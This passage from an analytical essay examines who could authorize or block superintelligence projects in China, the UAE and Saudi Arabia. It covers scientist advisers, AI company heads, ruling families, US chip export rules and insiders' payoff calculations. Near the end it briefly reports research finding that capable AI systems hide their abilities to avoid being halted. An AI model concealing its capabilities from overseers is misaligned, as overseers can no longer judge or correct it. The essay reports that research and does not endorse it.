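Scientists appear far more powerful in two older episodes. In March 1986 four veterans of China's nuclear and space programmes, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the paramount leader. They warned that America's missile defence plan and a European research programme called Eureka would leave China behind unless it followed the most advanced technologies. The letter reached Deng through his son-in-law, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, bypassing the ministries. Two days after the letter's date, Deng wrote on it that the matter needed a quick decision.

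The result was the 863 Program, named after the year and month. About 200 experts spent the following months on a plan, and that November the party and government approved about 10 billion yuan over 15 years. The program supported research in biotechnology, space, lasers, computing and other fields. Officials disagreed over whether it should mainly serve the military, and Deng decided in favour of civilian uses. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2025, was once a chief scientist in the program's information field.

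The four scientists chose the proposal that Deng considered, and without them there might have been no such programme that year. In veto player theory's terms, they came close to setting the agenda. But Deng could have ignored their letter, and he chose what the money was for. They were also asking a leader who already believed in science and technology to spend more on it. Nothing in this episode suggests that they could have stopped a programme he wanted.

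The case of Song Jian, a missile scientist, is more disputed. He specialised in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as rockets. On a trip to Europe in 1978 he met researchers who were applying similar methods to population. Back in Beijing, he and his colleagues used military computers to project that China would have more than four billion people within a century if women kept having three children each. They recommended that almost every couple stop at one. In September 1980 the party asked its members to have only one child.

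In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argued that Song's group was decisive because its equations had a prestige that the social sciences, ruined under Mao, could not match, and made a drastic policy look like the only scientific choice. Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang replied in *Population, Policy, and Politics* (2013) that this blames the scientists too much. Senior leaders were already promoting one child per couple in 1979, before Song's projections appeared in the newspapers, because they wanted faster growth in income per head. On this account, the equations justified a choice politicians had largely made.

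The second account seems closer to the truth about who authorized the policy, though Greenhalgh may well be right that Song made it harsher and more uniform. The experience of other experts also supports the second account. Ma Yinchu, an economist, argued for birth control in 1957, when Mao was turning against the idea, and lost the presidency of Peking University for it. Liang Zhongtang opposed the one-child rule and recommended two children, spaced well apart. In 1985 he won permission to try this, but only in one county in Shanxi. The county's birth rate stayed low, but the national policy lasted another thirty years.

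An adviser's proposal could thus become law within months if the leader was ready to hear it, while an adviser who told him to stop got a pilot scheme or a denunciation. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes Yao will talk Beijing out of superintelligence, but less so if Xi is already uneasy. A frightened leader would want a respected scientist to explain why China should hold back, much as Xi's predecessors wanted Song's curves.

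### The heads of AI companies

Unlike advisers, company heads control engineers, chips and working models. No known law would compel a founder such as Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek to attempt superintelligence, so he is closer to having a veto over a project at his own company than any general is. But his refusal would mostly help his competitors, and the state has several ways to change his mind.

Ownership is one way the state can influence a company. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats, and a fund linked to the internet regulator later took 1% of an Alibaba media business. These "golden shares" cost little and let an official see how the company is run. They seem to have been aimed more at content than at AI, but the same method would work for an AI laboratory. The state can also discourage travel. The Wall Street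 Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is the best test of what founders can do when the leadership acts against them. The authorities halted Ant Group's listing days after Jack Ma, the founder of its affiliate Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ma dropped out of public view for about three months. Alibaba paid a fine of 18.2 billion yuan in 2021. That July the government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which destroyed most of a large industry within weeks. The founders of ByteDance and Pinduoduo gave up their executive posts. Nobody of comparable standing fought back in public, and Ma, once China's most famous businessman, eventually gave up control of Ant.

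But the crackdown ended. By the spring of 2022 the economy was in trouble, technology shares had lost well over a trillion dollars in value, and officials began to promise support for internet companies. In early 2025, Singer and colleagues recount, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi soon after DeepSeek's success. Ma was at the same meeting with Xi. Companies have some leverage because the government needs their investment and jobs, and frightening them hurts the economy.

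That leverage works slowly and favours growth. It helped the industry win back permission to expand after several very bad years. A founder who wanted his country to stop building something could not use it, because it relies on the threat that less will get built, and he would have to convince the same leaders who minded that. Robin Li of Baidu did complain in 2023 that building one foundation model after another was a tremendous waste of resources. But Baidu already had one, and he was advising companies to build applications on the few that existed. Other companies ignored him.

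Perhaps for these reasons, Chinese founders have said little publicly about the dangers. Puel noted in September 2026 that they remained discreet while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown. Peng Zhang of z.AI, who signed the Statement, is an exception. A company head can therefore probably stop his own project unless the state insists, but he cannot stop anyone else's. The heads of the five or six leading laboratories could delay the whole country if they refused together. But they would have to organise first, and the crackdown was meant to prevent something very close to a private alliance of rich men with a common policy on a strategic technology.

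## Who authorizes AI projects in the Gulf monarchies?

The leading AI companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia belong largely to the state or the ruling family, and a senior royal chairs each of them. The people who could refuse a project are therefore mostly relatives of the ruler, along with a few officials in Washington. The Gulf has no private founder like DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who could in principle decline to develop AI further.

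### Ruling families as selectorates

In a talk transcribed in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita used the Saudi royal family as an example of a selectorate, the group of people who have a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition would then be the few senior princes, security chiefs and financiers the king needs to stay in power. Some of these are commoners, who have no formal say in the succession, so the theory's definitions don't quite fit a monarchy.

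The Saudi royal family has thousands of members, but most have no real voice. In 2006 King Abdullah set up an Allegiance Council of senior princes to approve the choice of crown prince, and by 2017 it had 34 members. If these 34 were the whole selectorate and the king needed the support of 18, he would have to pay each supporter about 10.6 per round, using the formula given earlier with revenue again at 1,000 per round and δ at 0.9. If he could draw the same 18 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, he would have to pay each only about 5.6.

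Michael Herb's *All in the Family* (1999) defines a dynastic monarchy as one in which members of the ruling family share the key ministries, such as defence, interior and foreign affairs, and other relatives hold posts throughout the government. Princes who lose a contest for the throne receive posts as compensation, which gives them a reason to accept the result. The kings of Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Iran gave their relatives few such posts, and all four monarchies fell between 1952 and 1979. The dynastic monarchies of the Gulf survived. Oil alone cannot explain the difference, since Iraq, Libya and Iran had it too. Monarchies can also survive without sharing power in this way, as those of Jordan and Morocco have.

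Selectorate theory treats private goods only as rewards, but a ministry with its own soldiers is also a means of removing the king. In 1964 senior Saudi princes deposed King Saud in favour of his half-brother Faisal. For decades afterwards, Prince Sultan ran the defence ministry, Prince Nayef the interior ministry and Prince Abdullah the National Guard. A king who pursued something that all three opposed would have risked being deposed.

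### Abu Dhabi

The Al Nahyan family of Abu Dhabi still fits Herb's description fairly well. Mohamed bin Zayed is ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE. Among his brothers, Mansour is a vice-president, Abdullah is foreign minister, and Tahnoon is national security adviser. In March 2023 Mohamed made his son Khaled crown prince, passing over his brothers. That same month Tahnoon became a deputy ruler and took over the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign wealth fund. This looks much like the compensation Herb described, though outsiders don't know what the brothers agreed.

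Tahnoon also runs AI policy. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) reports that Mohamed created the council by law in January 2024 to develop and carry out policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, and appointed Tahnoon to chair it. The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025) reports that Mohamed renewed its membership in October 2025 and kept Tahnoon in charge.

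The current council has 11 members, listed in the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. Khaled is vice-chairman. Other members include Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the state investor Mubadala, Sultan Al Jaber, who runs the national oil company, and Peng Xiao, chief executive of G42. Tahnoon chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, which builds models and data centres. He also chairs MGX, an investment company founded by Mubadala and G42 in 2024, which has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

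Tahnoon therefore sets AI policy, advises on national security, and chairs both the main developer and a fund that could pay for its work. By the four questions used earlier, he has authority over AI projects and controls things they need. He could probably also make his brother Mohamed suffer for ignoring him. But he isn't known to have stopped anything Mohamed wanted, and he may never have had reason to try, since he has been the main promoter of AI in Abu Dhabi. Apart from the rulers, he is the person in the Gulf most likely to hold a veto, though Mohamed could still replace the whole council with another resolution.

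The other six emirates have very little say in starting a project. Mohamed created the council as ruler of Abu Dhabi, and its remit is limited to Abu Dhabi, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. Under the federal constitution each emirate owns its natural resources, so Abu Dhabi can pay for data centres from its own oil revenue without asking Sharjah or Fujairah.

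Dubai has somewhat more influence because its ruler, Mohammed bin Rashid, is also the federal prime minister and appointed a minister for AI in 2017. His legal veto covers federal decisions such as ratifying a treaty, but he may find even that hard to use. In December 2009 Abu Dhabi provided $10 billion when a Dubai state company could not pay its debts. Because Dubai might need another rescue, he would presumably hesitate to block a treaty that Abu Dhabi wanted.

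### Riyadh after the detentions

The overlap of roles goes further in Saudi Arabia. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, prime minister since 2022, has chaired the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, since 2015. The fund owns Humain, the national AI company (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The crown prince launched Humain in May 2025 and chairs it, along with the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a state body founded in 2019 that sets AI policy.

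The officials who run these bodies for the crown prince seem unable to refuse him. In 2022 the New York Times reported that a panel that screens investments for the fund had objected to putting $2 billion into a new firm belonging to Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law. The fund's board, which the crown prince chairs, overruled the panel. An official who objected that Humain was going too far would presumably be overruled too.

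Mohammed bin Salman's relatives might have been a more serious obstacle. In June 2017 King Salman made him crown prince in place of his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef, reportedly with the approval of 31 of the 34 members of the Allegiance Council. Mohammed bin Nayef also lost the interior ministry, and a new agency under the king took over its domestic intelligence and counter-terrorism forces. On 4 November the king dismissed Miteb bin Abdullah, who commanded the National Guard. The authorities then detained Miteb and many other princes, ministers and businessmen, holding most of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The government said it had recovered more than 400 billion riyals (about $106 billion) in settlements.

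Mohammed had been defence minister since 2015, so within three years the family's other branches had lost all the forces that once let them threaten a king. None of them fought back. In March 2020 the authorities detained the former crown prince and Prince Ahmed, a brother of the king, who had reportedly voted against Mohammed's promotion. Princes still hold the defence and interior ministries and the National Guard, as Herb's model would predict. But most are young men who owe their careers to Mohammed or his father, and the defence minister is Mohammed's brother.

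Less than a year after the detentions, however, insiders may have delayed the crown prince's best-known economic policy, a plan to sell shares in Aramco, the state oil company. Mohammed had announced the plan in 2016. Reuters reported in August 2018 that King Salman had halted the sale after relatives, bankers and former oil executives warned him that it would force Aramco to disclose its finances. Saudi officials denied having abandoned the plan, and a smaller sale in Riyadh went ahead in December 2019.

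But they did so by persuading the king. The detentions probably ended the family's collective veto, but the king kept his own. Once Mohammed inherits the throne, nobody will be able to appeal to anyone above him, and Saudi Arabia will be very close to personalist rule. His relatives may matter again when they have to choose his successor, but he is only 41. In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita added that leaders can pay less for loyalty the longer they last, because supporters who have survived earlier purges feel safer.

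### Washington's veto

Gulf rulers cannot supply the chips for their AI projects themselves, because the region has no advanced chipmaker. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) described the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia. American law covers Nvidia's chips wherever the buyer is, so the US government can refuse a Gulf project the hardware it needs.

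In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from both countries because it feared that China would get hold of them. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, recounts that this halted or delayed flagship projects and caused great frustration in the Gulf. Around the same time, under American pressure, G42 began to remove its Chinese hardware, and it later announced that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Washington had thus held up projects that the rulers wanted and changed how G42, the Emirati national security adviser's own company, did business, which no one inside either country has done.

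The Trump administration has since relaxed the controls, though slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, if they met security and reporting requirements. Pietsch (2025) confirmed in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the limit applied to each company separately. Each company's limit is more than 2,000 times the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, even before counting the GB300's greater speed. But xAI's site in Memphis already had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in 2025, so neither company could have matched the leading laboratories with its allowance.

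A larger change came in July 2026 with the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It covers only the UAE, and leaves the two countries on very different terms:

| Buyer | American terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed and no end date |
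| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027, when the approval lapses unless the bureau extends it |
| Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI | No licence needed for them or their subsidiaries in the UAE |
| MGX | Licence needed for exports to the UAE, but the bureau intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones | Licence needed, or approval to join the list of exempt buyers |
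| Humain | Licence needed; up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents approved in November 2025 |

G42 and Core42 can keep their exemption by becoming American companies before the deadline or by applying for approval like anyone else. A few days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. The ruling family may therefore have to give up part of its main AI company to keep it supplied.

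The official reasons for the change had little to do with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its support in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. This resembles the trade in vetoes that Munger described.

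Some Americans doubted that the United States had made a good bargain. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the country got in return. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about the rule. The private interests of people abroad who can veto a Gulf project may therefore matter too, although none of this proves that the investment influenced the rule.

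Very few people exercise that veto. Under the July rule, the commerce secretary decides within 30 days whether to add a buyer to the exempt list, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Such rules do not legally require advance notice or public comment, so the administration could cancel the UAE's exemptions as quickly as it granted them.

Four months later the administration did tighten the rules, with different officials in charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the new rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies significant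 computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

The July exemptions do not override controls of this kind, so they probably do not protect G42 if it rents large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. The November rule also formally restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including one that Saudi Arabia has long been in.

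Washington's veto works best on future purchases, since refusing a licence does not remove chips already in Abu Dhabi. The US government has also used it almost entirely to keep technology away from China. No official document from 2025 or 2026 seems to make a Gulf company's supply depend on how capable its models are, and the Commerce Department justified the 2025 approvals as promoting American dominance in AI. The United States could very probably stop a Gulf attempt at superintelligence by withholding chips, but it has not yet shown interest in doing so.

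American companies also have some say. Humain added 84 megawatts of computing capacity in October 2026, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National. The customer will probably decide what to train in such a data centre, though a Saudi prince can decide whether it gets built.

### How the Gulf differs from China

The number of people whose agreement a project needs is probably small in all three countries. Xi may depend on no more people than Mohamed bin Zayed does, although the expert ratings discussed earlier give monarchies a much narrower base of support than China. The countries differ more in the layers below the ruler. Chinese ministries and provinces bargain over whatever Xi leaves open, and any of them could quietly delay a prohibition. Abu Dhabi's council includes the policymakers, the investors and the head of the main company, and the ruler's brother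 chairs it. If he and the ruler agreed to a ban, or agreed to break one, few people could obstruct them.

Chinese regulators mostly supervise companies that other people founded, whereas in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh the person who sets AI policy also chairs the company it applies to. A regulator who wanted to refuse G42 or Humain would therefore be refusing his own boss. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, could resign, but the ruling family could replace him.

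China is much less exposed to American chip controls than the Gulf monarchies are. The controls have slowed its developers, but Huawei makes an alternative, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms on which China can apply for some American chips. A Gulf ruler whom Washington refused could turn to Chinese suppliers, who, according to ECFR, offered their AI platforms with few restrictions when the Americans hesitated. These suppliers would struggle to replace Nvidia at the frontier, since China is short of advanced chips, and a ruler who relied on them would probably need Beijing's assent instead of Washington's.

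## Would those whose assent matters have reason to refuse?

Some of the people around Xi Jinping or a Gulf ruler might be able to stop a superintelligence project, at least if they acted together. Whether they would want to depends on what they expect to get out of it. For a member of the winning coalition, superintelligence has four main consequences:

- private gains, such as a seat on a new commission or contracts for a relative's company;
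- public gains, such as economic growth and a stronger country;
- a risk of catastrophe, which would fall on the elite as well as everyone else;
- a risk that the ruler will no longer need the member's support.

Ordinary citizens share the public gains and the risk of catastrophe. The private gains and the risk of losing the ruler's favour mostly concern insiders, so an insider may reasonably support a project that the public would refuse, or the reverse.

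### A security chief's calculation

Suppose a security chief's position is worth 100 to him now, counting pay, influence and personal safety. The project would add 40. It carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and a 30% chance that the ruler drops him afterwards, and either would leave him with nothing. Agreeing is therefore worth about 0.95 × 0.7 × 140 = 93 to him, so he should refuse. If the chance that the ruler drops him were only 10%, agreeing would be worth about 120, and he should agree. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated real ones.

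The ruler starts from the same 100 and gains the same 40, but nobody can drop him, so he expects 133. He should go ahead unless he puts the risk of catastrophe above about 29%. If the chief accepts the 5% figure for catastrophe, he should refuse once the chance of losing his place passes about 25%.

The ruler and the security chief would both turn against the project if a scientist convinced them that the risk of catastrophe was 30%. Evidence that AI could replace the security services would turn only the chief against it, and might make the ruler more eager to go ahead.

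Other changes to the example also affect the chief's answer:

| Change to the example | Value to the chief if the project goes ahead | Value if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 93 | 100 |
| A chief who loses his place keeps a pension worth 25 | Just over 100 | 100 |
| The ruler has a 20% chance of dropping him even without the project | 93 | 80 |
| A rival country will build superintelligence anyway, with the same 5% risk of catastrophe, and falling behind would cost him 10 | 93 | 86 |

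How much insiders would keep after being discarded depends partly on who owns the wealth AI creates. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that the result could be superabundance and unprecedented freedom, but explores an unlikely scenario in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy. In the first scenario, a retired general might live better than a serving one does today.

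In China, the chance that an official would lose office even without the project matters a great deal. Greitens recounts that Xi came to power shortly after the authorities had reportedly broken up a network of American informants, including some in the Ministry of State Security. The ministry was also rumoured to have ties to Zhou Yongkang, the jailed former security chief, and it became an early target of Xi's purges. A minister there can be purged whether or not the state builds advanced AI, so he should consider how much the project would add to that risk.

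The table assumes that the chief can stop the project. If he objects alone and fails, he still bears the risk of catastrophe, and the ruler has a new reason to get rid of him. If objecting raises his chance of losing his place from 30% to 60%, his expected payoff falls from 93 to 53, so he keeps quiet about a project he would rather stop. His colleagues may all be keeping quiet for the same reason.

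The ruler could also buy the chief off. Since the ruler expects to gain 33, he could give the chief 8 in advance and leave both better off. A promise to keep the chief on afterwards would be less convincing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models a bargain in which one side's power is rising. That side cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the weaker side may halt the process early, even where both would gain from continuing under a binding promise. The model is about humans and AI, so extending its result to a ruler and his supporters is an inference. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it, which makes the two cases fairly similar.

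Rulers have compensated insiders for policies that threatened them before. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his research on repression, Kaire (2026) explained that opening up an economy threatens regime insiders because it can create new rivals. Mexico's presidents went ahead with such reforms and compensated the party elite by cracking down on an opposition they had long tolerated. Insiders strong enough to cause trouble thus accepted a policy that endangered their influence, and the opposition suffered for it.

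### Could a ruler do without his supporters?

The 30% in the example depends on whether AI could do what supporters now do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served human interests largely because they needed humans to pay taxes, fight and run the administration. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces. It cannot antagonise them too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did, and they can refuse orders, individually or as whole organisations. AI that took over much of the policing and fighting would weaken both limits on the government.

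Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, but the comparison seems incomplete. Saudi kings with plenty of oil still had to satisfy princes who commanded soldiers, whereas a ruler with an automated army might not.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the argument to dictators. They need a coalition to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but AI that followed a dictator's commands could do both jobs. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, discuss automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. They see a danger of a "despotic Leviathan", a state whose powers of surveillance and control have grown too strong for society to check.

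Surveillance could weaken a ruler's generals years before machines are able to replace them. Boix (2021) points out in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that a dictator cannot tell whether his subordinates support him sincerely or are waiting for a chance to remove him. Better information about them would let him act before a coup began. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on automation and democracy, von Knebel (2026) expects drones to reduce governments' reliance on soldiers but not to replace them entirely in the near term.

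Kulveit and colleagues also explain why states would automate despite the risks. Rival states will be automating too, and if the government can control AI officials, they will not take bribes, build independent power bases or challenge authority on principle. The last two qualities would presumably appeal to a leader who has spent years purging generals he considered disloyal.

Selectorate theory suggests that insiders might lose little on average if AI replaced some of them. In the earlier example of a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 1,000, each member received about 10 per round. Suppose AI did the work of five of them for whoever held office. The ruler would need only five supporters, but so would a challenger, who could then offer each of his own about twice as much. By the same formula, the ruler would have to pay the remaining five about 20 each, so a member with an even chance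 of staying in the coalition could expect about 10, as before.

The result changes if the AI obeys only the current ruler. A challenger could then never take power, and the ruler would not have to pay anyone for loyalty. Insiders therefore have much more to fear from such an AI than from one that obeys whoever holds the office.

Such loyalty may be hard to achieve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that automated forces could make coups more likely, because insiders or foreign hackers might take control of them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. On this view, governments cannot reliably motivate or punish AI agents, which may act against the regime, and automation leaves many citizens redundant and angry. The paper calls efforts to motivate such agents futile, which seems too strong, but a ruler would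 need to trust an automated palace guard far more than anyone can trust current AI agents.

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect rulers to be safe either. Leaders who depend on AI for advice and drafting laws could stay in office while deciding very little. In the example, if the ruler thought his own chance of losing his place was above 25%, he would have as much reason to refuse as the chief.

Some supporters would be much harder to replace than others. In Mohseni's model, a supplier keeps leverage only if the buyer cannot get the same thing elsewhere, because competing suppliers undercut each other until they get no more than they would without a deal. By analogy, people who control chips, electricity or the AI models themselves should keep their bargaining power longer than army officers or provincial officials. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs Abu Dhabi's main AI company, has less reason to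 fear being replaced than an Emirati general.

Other people may replace the old elite before machines do. Kaire suggests that China's AI industry could produce a new elite whose success depends on Xi. This would give him another base of support and more freedom in dealing with established insiders, though Kaire adds that nobody yet knows how far this will go.

Generals and police chiefs have some of the strongest reasons to oppose superintelligence, but in China they probably can't veto the start of a civilian project. The fund managers, company heads and officials who have the power to refuse, because they control what a project needs, are more likely to gain from it.

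### What facial recognition has changed

The best evidence on whether AI strengthens an autocracy comes from facial recognition in China, a much simpler technology than advanced AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) identified 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020, and about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. It then compared purchases with unrest by prefecture (an administrative area below the province) and by quarter.

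Local security agencies bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest. Purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher when unrest was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much something typically varies). To rule out other local changes that might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest predicted by the weather. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

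Finding out whether the technology reduced unrest was harder, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most AI. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, which does not depend on what the police have bought. They used an algorithm to identify which conditions made unrest more likely, based on 18 weather measures and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether those conditions had less effect where the police already had more AI.

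A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, although cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing and not from better-run local government. The main estimate is fairly imprecise, though, and is significant at the usual 5% level in only two of the four versions and at the 10% level in the others.

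The companies benefited as well. Two years after its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. The companies thus gained from repression and had an interest in more of it.

The most direct evidence on whether AI replaces a ruler's supporters is its effect on police jobs. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the claim that security forces will need fewer people. But the technology replaced constables, while their chiefs chose what to buy and gained more control over the streets. A police chief who judged superintelligence by this experience would expect it to increase his power.

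The findings also concern public unrest. They do not show whether AI protects a ruler from his own colleagues, and he would need that protection to do without a general. Beraja and coauthors explicitly avoid claiming that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

### Why have security chiefs not objected?

The public statements of the heads of armies, police forces and intelligence agencies show little sign of firm opposition to superintelligence, though these officials should be among its firmest opponents if AI threatens to replace them. Most of the evidence comes from China's Ministry of State Security, because comparable statements from Gulf security chiefs or the heads of China's police and armed forces are hard to find.

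In 2023, Cai reported in the South China Morning Post that the ministry expected AI to change national security in the near future, possibly fundamentally. The risks it listed included data leaks, cyberattacks, data manipulation and effects on the economy and the military. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the minister, Chen Yixin, said the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity was foreign governments' attempts to suppress its cyber technology industry and block its international cooperation.

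In April 2026 Chen published an article in *Qiushi* that began with the party's principle of coordinating development and security (*Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*). Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the article's six categories of threat: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported that he treated military AI as an important part of that contest. By September he was calling for both stronger security reviews and faster research into chips.

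The simplest explanation is that security chiefs fear their rivals more than they fear being replaced. Chen's statements fit this well. If he believes that the United States will build superintelligence whatever China does, the last row of the table applies to him, where the project is worth 93 to him and stopping it is worth 86.

He may also not foresee the danger to his own position, but his silence is poor evidence of that, because a minister who saw the danger would have good reason not to write about it in *Qiushi*. Warning that AI would let the general secretary manage without the security services would suggest that their loyalty depends on his needing them.

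Other chiefs may expect to run the systems themselves. Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser, almost certainly does. Chen may also hope that his ministry will run the platform he requested to monitor AI risks. They may be right for some years, because a surveillance system needs people to choose its targets and check its results. But superintelligence would by definition do that work better than people, and the ruler could then give it the job.

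Even chiefs who see the danger would have trouble acting together. Private conversations among officers are already risky in China, and Boix's argument implies that AI surveillance will make them riskier over time. Automation is also likely to arrive gradually, like the power grabs Svolik described, first as cameras and then as drones and software that drafts orders. The chiefs are best able to resist at the beginning, when evidence of the danger is weakest.

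They may also misjudge how far the technology has come. In one of Mohseni's results, highly capable AI systems hide their abilities if revealing them would lead humans to call a halt. A ruler who expected his generals to object would have a similar reason to hide his AI's abilities from them.

So a security chief has good reason to refuse only if he expects to lose his place, has colleagues he can trust, and does not think a rival will build superintelligence anyway. An international ban could meet the last condition. If Chen believed that the United States had also stopped, stopping would again be worth 100 to him, against 93 for going ahead. He might then support a ban that bound both countries while opposing a pause by China alone.

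## Should a buy-in condition target these people instead of the public?

If a treaty that also bound the United States could win over a minister like Chen Yixin, campaigners might achieve more by persuading people like him than by persuading the Chinese public. They could even rewrite the buy-in condition so that a ban on superintelligence would end when the people able to stop a project agreed to lift it.

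### The case for asking the elite

David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that every ruler depends on somebody's opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to persuade the mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power. A buy-in condition that requires the assent of an authoritarian state's public therefore targets the wrong people. Humain could carry on as before even if nine in ten Saudis told a pollster that they opposed superintelligence, but it would have to stop if the crown prince opposed it.

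Diplomats can also reach the people at the top. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described a summit without major breakthroughs, but the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name overstates the scope of the talks, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Beijing's announcement calls them an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major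 military decisions made with AI, though neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Authoritarian rulers have accepted bans before without consulting their publics. Saudi Arabia joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1988, China in 1992 and the UAE in 1995. A ban on superintelligence would probably not hold if such governments rejected it, because they control the territory where inspectors would have to work. Scher and colleagues therefore propose offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions if that fails.

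An elite might speak for the public in a limited way. In a 1792 letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe about whether Irish Catholics should have the vote, Edmund Burke accepted that people can represent others who did not choose them if they share the same interests and feelings. Members of the Politburo share everyone's interest in avoiding extinction, so if they refused to risk it, they would protect a shopkeeper in Chengdu as well as themselves. But Burke added that this kind of representation does not last long unless some actual representation supports it.

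### The case against

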